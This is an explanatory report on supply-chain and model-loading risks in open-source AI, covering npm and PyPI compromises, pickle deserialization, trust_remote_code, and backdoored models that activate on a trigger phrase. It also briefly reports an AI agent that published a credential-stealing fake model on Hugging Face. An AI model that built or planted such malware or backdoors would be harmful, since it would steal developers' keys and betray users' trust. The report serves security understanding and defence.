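# Security risks of open-source AI assets on GitHub and Hugging Face, compared with ordinary open-source software

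## What is shared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and how does it differ from ordinary software?

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and share its source code. Nearly all modern programs, including commercial ones, contain a good deal of it. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems share their work in much the same way, mainly by publishing code on the website GitHub and trained models on the website Hugging Face. An *AI asset* is anything shared for building AI systems, whether code, a trained model, a configuration file, a dataset or a demonstration application.

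Anyone who downloads an AI asset relies on the people who made it and on everything those people had downloaded. Ordinary software has had the same problem for decades, and most of the terms used to describe it come from there.

### Repositories, packages and dependencies

A *repository* is a project's folder on a site such as GitHub, together with a record of every change to it. Each entry in that record is a *commit*. A *maintainer* is someone with permission to change the repository. Outsiders can propose a change by sending a *pull request*, which a maintainer accepts or rejects, or they can copy the whole repository to their own account and work on the copy.

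Most developers get other people's code as a *package* rather than straight from a repository. A package is a finished version of the code, which the maintainers bundle under a name and version number and upload to a *package registry*, such as PyPI for the programming language Python or npm for JavaScript. A program that needs the package lists it as a *dependency*. An installer then fetches the package and whatever it depends on in turn, so a short list of dependencies can bring in code by many strangers. A program's *software supply chain* is all the code, tools, accounts and services from other parties on which it depends.

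A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or run commands on someone else's machine. Most vulnerabilities are accidental. Maintainers usually fix them by correcting the code and releasing it under a higher version number, and everyone who depends on the package is then supposed to upgrade.

### The two platforms and their owners

GitHub is by far the larger site. It had more than 180 million users and 630 million software projects in October 2025, according to the company's annual figures, reported in heise online's *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"* (2025). Under one per cent of those projects, 4.3 million, are related to AI, according to the forum post *More than 1.1 million public repositories now use an LLM SDK*, which draws on the same figures. However, AI now produces much of the code on the site. More than 40 per cent of the pull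 requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026).

Hugging Face is the largest *model hub*, a site where people publish and download trained models. (Kaggle and the Chinese site ModelScope are others.) Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of Hugging Face's public model repositories in November 2026 and counted 3,273,389. A crawl on 28 February for *Learning From the Best* (2026) had found 2,669,509, so the hub gained about 600,000 in nine months, a rise of 23 per cent. These figures count repositories, a great many of which hold altered copies of the same few models. In September, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the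 site also had more than 18 million users, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications.

Microsoft owns GitHub. Hugging Face is still an independent company, but the chipmaker Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, who leads Nvidia, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform for every model builder. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of 4 December the sale had not closed, and Nvidia was aiming for the first half of 2027, if regulators agree (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). Ownership has some bearing on security, since whoever runs a hub decides how to check uploads and what to take down.

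### Inside a model repository

A model page on Hugging Face looks a lot like a project page on GitHub. It has an owner, a description, a commit history and a place for discussion and pull requests. Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, who compared the two sites, locate the main difference in the files: GitHub repositories primarily hold source code, and Hugging Face repositories primarily hold *weights*, the numbers that a model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. A repository for a language model usually has most of these parts:

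| Part | What it holds | Can it execute anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Depends on the file format |
| Configuration | Settings such as the model's type and vocabulary size | No, though it can direct the loading program to Python files |
| Tokenizer | Rules for cutting text into the units that the model processes | Normally not |
| Chat template | A script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Yes, inside a template engine |
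| Custom loading code | Python files, often for unusual model designs | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Model card | A description for human readers | No |

The file format matters because sharing a trained model requires writing it from a computer's memory to disk, a step called *serialization*. Loading, or *deserialization*, reverses this step. A single command reads the file, rebuilds the model's structure and restores the weights. The detection tool in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) has to handle 36 formats from 17 software frameworks. PyTorch, a widely used framework, relies on *pickle*, a format built into Python whose files can run code as they load. *Safetensors* files store only weights and contain no code to run. File names don't reliably identify the format. Ali and Case note that a file ending in ".bin" may be any of three kinds, two of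 them pickle.

*GGUF* is a single-file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file can carry a chat template as well as weights, so Ali and Case are not quite right to class it with Safetensors as a format that holds only weights.

Users seldom see the template. A language model takes in one continuous text, so software has to join the system's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and mark where each begins. The template is a script that does this, using conditions and loops. The one in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF*, a copy of a small language model, goes through each message part by part, can number the images, and stops with an error if the system's instructions contain an image. If an application gives the model tools to use, the template also adds instructions on how to call them. The model therefore reads text that the user did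 not type. Authors write GGUF templates in a language named Jinja2, which, as the software security company JFrog points out, can execute arbitrary Python code unless the program that runs it confines it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment.

Hugging Face has two other kinds of repository. Datasets hold examples for training or testing models. *Spaces* hold applications that run on Hugging Face's servers, typically web pages where visitors can try a model. Apart from the model inside it, a Space is an ordinary program with ordinary dependencies.

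### From training code to application

Suppose a university group wants a model that summarises medical notes, and starts with code on GitHub. Lazarine and colleagues give the example of a repository by the user tkipf, which contains the training data, a file that defines the model's architecture, another that trains it, and a README file that explains how it works. The group's repository would look similar, and it would depend on packages such as PyTorch. Several people could already interfere at this stage: a contributor whose harmful pull request the maintainers miss, someone who has stolen a maintainer's password, anyone who controls one of the packages, and anyone who supplied the training data.

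The group then runs the code, perhaps for weeks, and uploads the resulting weights to Hugging Face. With ordinary software, a suspicious user can, at least in principle, build the program from its source and compare the result with the published file. Repeating a training run takes the same data, the same or similar hardware, and a lot of money, and even then the weights may not match exactly. So a downloader has to trust that the weights came from that code. Often only a link in the model card connects the two sites, and Lazarine and colleagues found that the source code behind Hugging Face models is "not readily available". The publisher, anyone who has stolen the publisher's login, and impostors could all interfere at this point. In May 2026, for example, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a copy of an OpenAI release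 with a malicious Python file added.

Other people then make *derivative models*. They fine-tune the original (train it a bit further on new examples), merge it with another model, or *quantize* it (store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine). They can change the weights, rewrite the chat template and add files, and they publish the result under a separate account. The security company Pillar Security counted over 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88 per cent of them in GGUF format. It says third parties redistribute many of these with almost nothing to show where parts such as the template came from.

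Someone who converts a model can reach far more machines than whoever trained it. Hugging Face's *Models* page, a live listing, at one point showed 117,000 beside the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 1.38 million beside a GGUF version from another account. For a model named flint, the figures were 14,000 for the original and 178,000 for the copy. The page does not label these numbers, but they appear to be downloads, which would mean each copy had about twelve times as many as its original. Two cases from a list of trending models don't establish a general rule.

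Finally, a hospital's software developer writes a few lines of code that name a model repository. A library downloads the files, loads them and starts answering requests. If the repository includes custom loading code, the developer may have to turn on the *trust_remote_code* setting, which lets the author's Python files run on the hospital's machine. Anyone who could interfere at an earlier stage can still do so through whatever they left in the files. The developer's own packages add more people who could interfere, as does the model's *inference endpoint* (the address where other programs send inputs and get the model's answers) if outsiders can reach it.

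### Old risks and new ones

Lazarine and colleagues name three risks that AI assets share with all open-source software. The first is the *supply chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with something the target's program depends on, rather than the program itself. The second is that attackers can search public code for flaws, just as defenders can. The third is the *malicious contribution*, a harmful change made directly to a repository or library. These risks overlap, since a malicious contribution to a popular library is a supply chain attack on everybody who uses it. Lazarine and colleagues also hold that AI makes the damage worse, because organisations often deploy it where a lot is at stake. That is plausible, but they cite it from other work and do not measure it.

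They also add three risks specific to AI. Insecure deserialization means loading a model file in a way that lets the file run an attacker's commands. Insecure training can let someone influence what the model learns. Insecure inference endpoints expose a running model, and perhaps the data behind it, to outsiders.

The label "AI-specific" is loose, because programmers knew that pickle files from strangers were dangerous long before model hubs existed. In their catalogue of the checks that security scanners perform, Lazarine and colleagues themselves list unsafe use of pickle under insecure functions and modules, alongside unsupported libraries. They reserve the AI-specific category there for leaks of sensitive information and attempts to fool a model with altered data. The deserialization risk is new mostly in its scale, as millions of people now exchange pickle files.

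### Where a model departs from a package

The clearest difference is that nobody can read weights the way they read source code. A reviewer can follow a Python file line by line, but the small Qwen model above consists of about 773 million numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule that anyone wrote. Compiled programs are also hard to read. An analyst with the right tools can recover their instructions, but no comparable tool can turn a set of weights into a full account of what the model will do.

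People who install a package know that it is a program, but people who download a model may well think of it as a big table of numbers. That is true of a Safetensors file but not of a pickle file, which can run code when it is loaded. The danger comes partly from the format and partly from the mistaken belief, so changing the format removes only part of it. A model saved as Safetensors can still come with templates and custom loading code.

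PyPI does not let publishers replace the files of an existing release, so a version number always points to the same code. Hugging Face repositories keep their history, and users can request a particular commit, but the common loading tools fetch the latest state by default. Modified versions also tend to appear as new repositories under new owners, and corrections to the original do not automatically reach these copies. GitHub forks have the same weakness, but most users of a package get it from the registry, where the maintainers' next release will reach them.

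Developers also disclose very little about what their models were made from. Of the 373,634 models whose details Lazarine and colleagues collected between February 2023 and January 2024, 56 per cent had a software library listed and 5 per cent had a training dataset listed. Nearly a quarter had no descriptive content. The hub has since grown several times over, and many of the bare entries are probably abandoned experiments that no one uses. An empty field also doesn't prove that a developer hid anything. But developers of ordinary packages tend to find out when they haven't declared a dependency, because the package breaks on the first machine that lacks it, whereas a model runs whether or not its dataset is declared.

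The last difference is that a model can do something harmful because of what it learned, even if its files are flawless, in a safe format and from an honest publisher. A vulnerability in ordinary software is in the code, where a programmer can find the faulty line and change it. Learned behaviour has no such line to correct, so the usual remedy is to retrain the model or stop using it. Someone may even have planted the harmful behaviour on purpose. Such a *backdoor* stays dormant until the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored summariser of medical notes would work normally except on notes that contain a certain phrase.

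## How do attacks on software packages reach AI projects?

Planting a backdoor in a model takes some knowledge of machine learning, but an attacker can get into an AI project through its software packages without any. The university group that trains a summariser of medical notes and the hospital that uses it both install packages from PyPI. If one of those packages is malicious, it runs with the same access to the machine as the rest of their program. The malicious code may not come from the package's authors. In several of the cases below, their code on GitHub was clean, but users were installing different, malicious code.

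### How attackers subvert an honest package

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) sorts 107 ways of attacking a supply chain into a tree, drawing on 183 scientific works as well as blog posts and incident reports. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, 2023) raised the number to 117. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal of getting malicious code into a package that other people will download and run. An attacker can create and advertise a new malicious package, publish one under a name that people will confuse with a real package, or subvert the real package. Subversion is by far the largest branch, because a project has many accounts, machines and services that someone could break into.

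Attacks that use look-alike names are easy because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the original package. They catch people who mistype or half-remember a name. The taxonomy's examples include "dajngo" for "django" and "request" for "requests". According to earlier research that Ladisa and colleagues cite, this was the most common kind of attack, ahead of taking over maintainers' accounts.

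*Dependency confusion* affects people who type the right package name. Organisations often keep their own packages on a private registry, and an installer may look for a package both there and on PyPI. If an attacker registers the same name on PyPI, the installer may select the public copy under its rules of precedence. The taxonomy groups this with other ways to mask a legitimate package, such as redirecting the victim's connection to another server. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies, one of which kept internal copies of packages it had checked so that a later request would not fetch an outsider's package instead.

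The other two routes go through the project itself. Maintainers usually publish with a *token*, a long secret string that a program uses instead of a password. Anyone who copies the token can publish a new version under the package's real name, and users who ask for the latest version will get it.

Many projects also have a *build pipeline*, a series of automated steps that test the source code, turn it into a package and upload it. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, where each series of steps is a *workflow*. An attacker who interferes with a step can add malicious code after the maintainers have reviewed the source. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 developers and found that 64 per cent knew of attacks during the build, the lowest share for any main type of attack.

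The tree leaves out insiders but includes outsiders who win a maintainer's trust, which is how someone got a backdoor into the compression library xz in 2024.

### The npm worm and its successors

An attack on ordinary JavaScript packages best shows how these methods combine. In September 2025, a *worm* (a program that spreads copies of itself) named Shai-Hulud began moving through npm. It started with the package @ctrl/tinycolor, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025).

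CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how the malware spread. Once on a developer's machine, it searched for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent these to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. Then it logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to the developer's other packages, and published new versions of them. When other developers installed those versions, the process began again on their machines. Ladisa and colleagues had allowed for such a loop in their tree, where one way to take over a maintainer's computer is through a malicious package, which leads back to the root.

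On 23 September, Singapore's agency reported over 180 infected packages and CISA reported over 500. Six days later, the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) also reported over 500, with the number still rising. The infected packages included some from CrowdStrike, a large security company.

A further wave reached packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman, along with hundreds of supporting libraries, according to BeyondMachines. A variant named ChainDrop appeared in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 400 affected packages. On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 and traced the attack to compromised GitHub accounts behind Keyv, Cacheable and other popular libraries.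 Early counts of a spreading worm are evidently rough. The two billion monthly installs are the packages' normal traffic, not a number of infected machines.

In September, the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases that npm's malware scanning had missed (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described the pattern as ordinary. Trent writes that a script that runs during installation downloads Bun, a legitimate JavaScript program, and uses it to run the hidden code. The installation finishes without errors, and most developers never notice the attack.

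### torchtriton, December 2022

The best-known case of dependency confusion in AI involved PyTorch. Its developers publish *nightly builds*, automatic daily versions with the newest and least tested code. In December 2022, the Linux builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which the project kept on its own registry. Someone registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded an altered copy. The installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence over the project's registry, so people who used pip to install a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got the altered copy. The developers learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December.

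The altered package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username, and the *environment variables*, settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. It also read the machine's list of user accounts, the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory, and the folder of SSH keys, which give access to other computers, but it skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes. It sent the data out hidden in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find a website's address.

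PyTorch's notice gives no download count, so the number of victims is unknown. Users of the stable version were safe. For those who installed the copy, the program ran only if their code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, recorded a statement by the uploader, who denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Outsiders cannot check that. The developers renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

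### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes a popular library for recognising objects in images. On 4 December 2024, a GitHub user named openimbot opened two strange-looking draft pull requests in its repository. No maintainer had to accept the proposed changes, because one of the project's workflows ran automatically on outsiders' pull requests. The workflow pasted the pull request's branch name into a command, so a name containing commands could make the build machine run them. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that someone had already reported a similar flaw in another Ultralytics repository.

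The attacker used this access to poison the *cache*, a store of files that GitHub Actions keeps so that later runs don't have to fetch or build them again. When the project's genuine release workflow next ran, it took files from the cache, packed malicious code into version 8.3.41 and uploaded it to PyPI. The developers then released 8.3.42 to fix the problem, but that version was infected too. At the September 2024 meeting that Rahman and colleagues describe, a practitioner had already named cache poisoning on GitHub Actions as a threat.

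According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker then published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly with a PyPI token that the maintainers had not revoked. The token may have been left over from before the project adopted short-lived credentials. Fixing the workflow alone would therefore not have ended the attack.

The malicious code downloaded XMRig, a program that uses a computer's processor to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the infected versions were available for over 12 hours in total between 4 and 7 December. Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) gives almost 60 million downloads for the library, but that figure measures its popularity, not the number of victims.

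Users discovered the attack when one noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub and another saw that their processor was running at 100 per cent, according to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*. Developers of other programs that included the library, such as the image generator ComfyUI, then reported cryptocurrency mining in their own applications. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that public discussion threads can serve as an early warning system. However, users noticed this attack because a miner is conspicuous. They would have had much less to notice if the program had copied a few keys and stopped.

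### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call hundreds of language models from different companies. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026. The March attack is the strongest candidate for the year's most serious compromise of an AI package, because the registry itself counted more than 119,000 downloads.

On 19 March, attackers compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM used in its build pipeline. Through Trivy, they obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March they bypassed the project's usual release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the source code on GitHub was not affected.

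LiteLLM version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the part that runs as a server. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python executes every time it starts, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM. The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it also searched for cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks like the project's own but isn't.

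As with Ultralytics, the attackers' own mistake exposed the attack. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, and Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed the theft without that bug.

Sources disagree on how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to *quarantine*, the point at which the registry blocks further installs. NHS Digital's alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours later. The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the number of downloads. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every one had been of a malicious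 version. LiteLLM itself warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected.

PyPI also used the normal rate to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs were *unpinned*, so they took whatever version was newest. People who had pinned a version were protected, as were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle of the program with everything it needs to run, because it had fixed versions of its dependencies. These figures do not count victims, since one company's automated tests can download a package hundreds of times a day.

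LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived publishing credentials, but on 21 October attackers published another malicious release, 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October someone used it to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that stolen GitHub credentials let the attackers both submit the malicious release and approve it themselves.

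This time the Docker images also contained the malware, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), so using the official image no longer protected users. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two files that ran whenever Python started, one to steal credentials and one to maintain a backdoor. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware could also load further code from a remote server. The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000.

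Less than a month later, attackers hijacked the PyPI package of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. They published two malicious releases in 33 minutes, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. The malware again ran every time Python started and looked for secrets from Microsoft's cloud and GitHub Actions.

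### Are AI projects more exposed than other software?

Attackers used the same methods in these cases as they use against everyone else. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March campaign from Trivy to a worm on npm, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM, and on 27 March to telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Most of these have nothing to do with AI, and the attackers seem to have targeted whatever their stolen credentials let them access. As a rough comparison, telnyx was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM.

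AI projects may be at greater risk because they have many dependencies, which change quickly. Nguyen and colleagues collected 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub and analysed a sample of 753 posts. Incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems. But they studied only AI projects, so we can't tell from their results whether other projects have fewer such problems. We also can't compare the large share of unpinned LiteLLM installs with other software, because PyPI published no matching figure for a package outside AI. The torchtriton attack hit only people who wanted PyTorch's newest code, which suggests that haste is part of the risk. But JavaScript programs also have sprawling dependencies, as ChainDrop's reach shows, so the evidence here only suggests that AI projects are more exposed than other software.

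The evidence that attackers choose AI packages for their users' graphics processors (GPUs) is weaker, and none of these incidents shows it. AI developers often work on machines with expensive GPUs, which would seem attractive to attackers who want to mine cryptocurrency. The Ultralytics attackers did install a miner, XMRig, but it mines mainly on ordinary processors, and the user who reported it saw the load there. Ladisa and colleagues had already listed miners among the usual payloads of package attacks in general.

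The Shai-Hulud worm stole cloud keys from JavaScript developers, but AI projects also hold keys that give access to paid language models. The October LiteLLM malware searched for these keys, which is direct evidence of a risk particular to AI. It also took ordinary cloud credentials, and according to Martin, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the logins could reach. LiteLLM's users are especially exposed because the library is designed to connect to many model providers and needs a key for each.

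Two weeks earlier, a Shai-Hulud variant in the npm package of the AI company Tensorlake had searched for configuration files for Anthropic's Claude, as well as Amazon and Kubernetes credentials. Cross (2026) adds in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that the worm deleted the user's home directory if anyone revoked the stolen GitHub tokens, which is normally the first thing a victim should do. A worm in any other package could search for the same Claude files, so it could also steal keys from programmers who use an AI coding assistant but don't build AI.

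## Why can loading a model run an attacker's code?

A hospital developer who loads a model that summarises medical notes can run an attacker's code even if every package on the machine is genuine. This happens when the weights file is itself a small program that runs when loaded, or when the repository includes Python files that the loading library executes.

### A weights file made of instructions

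Pickle, Python's general tool for saving data, can write almost any *object* (a piece of data together with the functions that belong to it) to a file from which another program can rebuild it. A comment in Python's source code defines a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is a part of Python that reads instructions from the file and carries them out one at a time.

The pickle machine keeps its intermediate results on a *stack*, a pile where instructions add and remove items at the top. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The language is still dangerous because it can import and call any function that Python can find, and that function isn't bound by the pickle machine's limits.

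*Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* takes apart a pickle of six instructions that runs an operating system command. If we put in Python's print function, which only displays text, we get a harmless file with the same structure:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

Each instruction is a single character, such as "c" for GLOBAL or "R" for REDUCE, and some have text after them. The machine works through the file like this:

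| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, "builtins print" | Imports the function print | print |
| MARK | Puts down a marker | print, marker |
| STRING, "hello" | Adds the text | print, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes off the function and its arguments, calls the function, and adds the result | None |
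| STOP | Returns the top item to the program that loaded the file | empty |

A program that loads this file displays "hello" and receives None, Python's value for "nothing", instead of a model. An attacker would call a function more useful to them than print, and could follow it with the instructions for a working model so that the victim notices nothing. Inspecting the loaded model doesn't prevent the attack, because the function has already run by then.

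Real model files are longer but work in the same way. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a framework may pack the pickle instructions inside an archive such as a ZIP file. The framework finds the instructions, the pickle machine executes them, and the resulting objects make up the model. A harmless model file also imports and calls functions, typically to rebuild its arrays of numbers, so the presence of GLOBAL and REDUCE doesn't show whether a file is malicious. That depends on which functions the file calls and with what arguments. Even this can be hard to see, because Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can change one of Python's internal lookup tables and then fetch a function by number, without ever naming it.

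### Why nobody can patch pickle

Pickle calls functions because some objects are more than plain data. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) illustrates this with an object from a small library. The object's weights are in a separate file, so copying its contents would not bring them back. The library's author therefore gives the object a method named \_\_reduce\_\_, which returns the name of the weights file and a function to read it. When someone saves the object, pickle writes the function's name and its argument into the saved file, and when someone loads it, the pickle machine calls the function. An attacker uses the same mechanism to call a different function.

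Python's developers have documented this behavior since at least 2004, when the Python 2.4 manual explained in *Subclassing Unpicklers* that loading a pickle will by default import any class it finds there. The current documentation warns that the pickle module "is not secure" and that people should load only data they trust. The format depends on function calls made during loading, so removing them would break a great many existing files, including harmless models.

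A framework can still limit which functions a file may call. PyTorch does this with a setting named *weights_only*, on by default since version 2.6. The pickle machine still runs, but it can import only a short list of approved functions for rebuilding arrays of numbers and simple values.

Kellas and colleagues tested how many existing models would load under this restriction. They were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of these, or 15.4 per cent, at least one model needed a function outside the list. Many of the missing functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. Users can add functions to the list, but they then have to decide for themselves which are safe.

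Some libraries switch the restriction off for their users. flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading command, so anyone who loads a model the way flair instructs gets unrestricted pickle without touching the setting. Kellas and colleagues had to go through one popular flair model's instructions by hand and read flair's source code before concluding that the model was harmless. Few users would do that for every download, so the researchers built a loader that works out a separate list of permitted functions for each library.

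### Python files next to the weights

Loading a model can also run code more openly, from Python files stored in the repository next to the weights. Most language models follow one of a few standard designs, and libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers already contain the code for those. When researchers invent a new design, they supply these files themselves, because the library has no code for it and the weights are useless without code.

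A model's configuration file, config.json, can have an entry named auto_map, which lists the Python file that defines each part of the model. When a developer loads the model, Transformers reads this entry and, if the developer has set trust_remote_code to true, downloads and runs the listed files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose repository includes a Python file defining its configuration. Files loaded this way run with the same privileges as any other Python program the developer starts, so they can read the developer's documents and keys and send them anywhere.

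The setting allows either all of the code in a file or none of it, so a user can't allow the part that defines the model and forbid the part that opens a network connection. Unless the user has named a particular commit, the permission also covers any code that the owner, or someone with the owner's password, adds later.

Loading a model can run an attacker's code even if the model has no real weights. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Its auto_map entry led to a credential-stealing program that would run before the library read any weights. A second model from the same account had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, which discovered them, found no sign of a real victim.

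Siddiq and colleagues measured how often models come with custom loading code on five platforms:

| Platform | Repositories | With custom loading code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |

Only a small minority of models on the three large platforms come with custom code. But these figures are for repositories, not downloads, and a model like DeepSeek-R1 has far more users than most. On Hugging Face, 64 per cent of the models with custom code generate text. The number of new models with custom code peaked there at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new families of models. The count also depends on tags and file names, so it probably includes some models that would load without their extra files.

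The figure for PyTorch Hub is small because it covers only the 26 projects on the hub's approved list, a tiny part of what a user can load. The hub's loading command also accepts the address of any public GitHub repository, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. It then downloads that repository and runs its loading script.

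Siddiq and colleagues also assessed the quality of the code by running several automated tools on the Python files that could run during loading, 67,009 out of 128,487. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that had custom code, but over three quarters of its findings were assert statements, a debugging aid that is seldom dangerous. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6 per cent, and about two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle. So a user who allows the Python files may be allowing unrestricted pickle as well. A search for known malware patterns matched 7 per cent of the repositories, but more than four fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The study therefore shows that a lot of custom code is careless, but provides very little evidence about how much of it is malicious.

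Users don't always know what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read just over 600 developer discussions about these settings and found that many people thought trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model.

### Code that ran without permission

In 2026, researchers published several flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries that let a repository's Python files run even when the user leaves trust_remote_code off, which should prevent this.

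One was in Transformers, where a model's configuration file could name a second repository as the source of a faster routine for *attention*, the calculation by which a language model relates each word to the others. The library then downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it without checking trust_remote_code. Pluto Security found the flaw, and its report, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, traces it to several decisions that were harmless separately. Transformers copied every entry in the configuration file into its internal settings, including a private one that users were never supposed to set. It removed this entry when saving a configuration, but not when reading one.

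The accounts differ on how many people were at risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0. Pluto Security found that the flaw affected only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, released between August 2025 and March 2026, and only on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because the company identified the release that introduced the faulty code. It counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period but only 1.7 million of kernels. It argues that this "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, because people who run models on expensive GPUs are the most likely to have kernels. That may be true, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that the great majority of users were safe.

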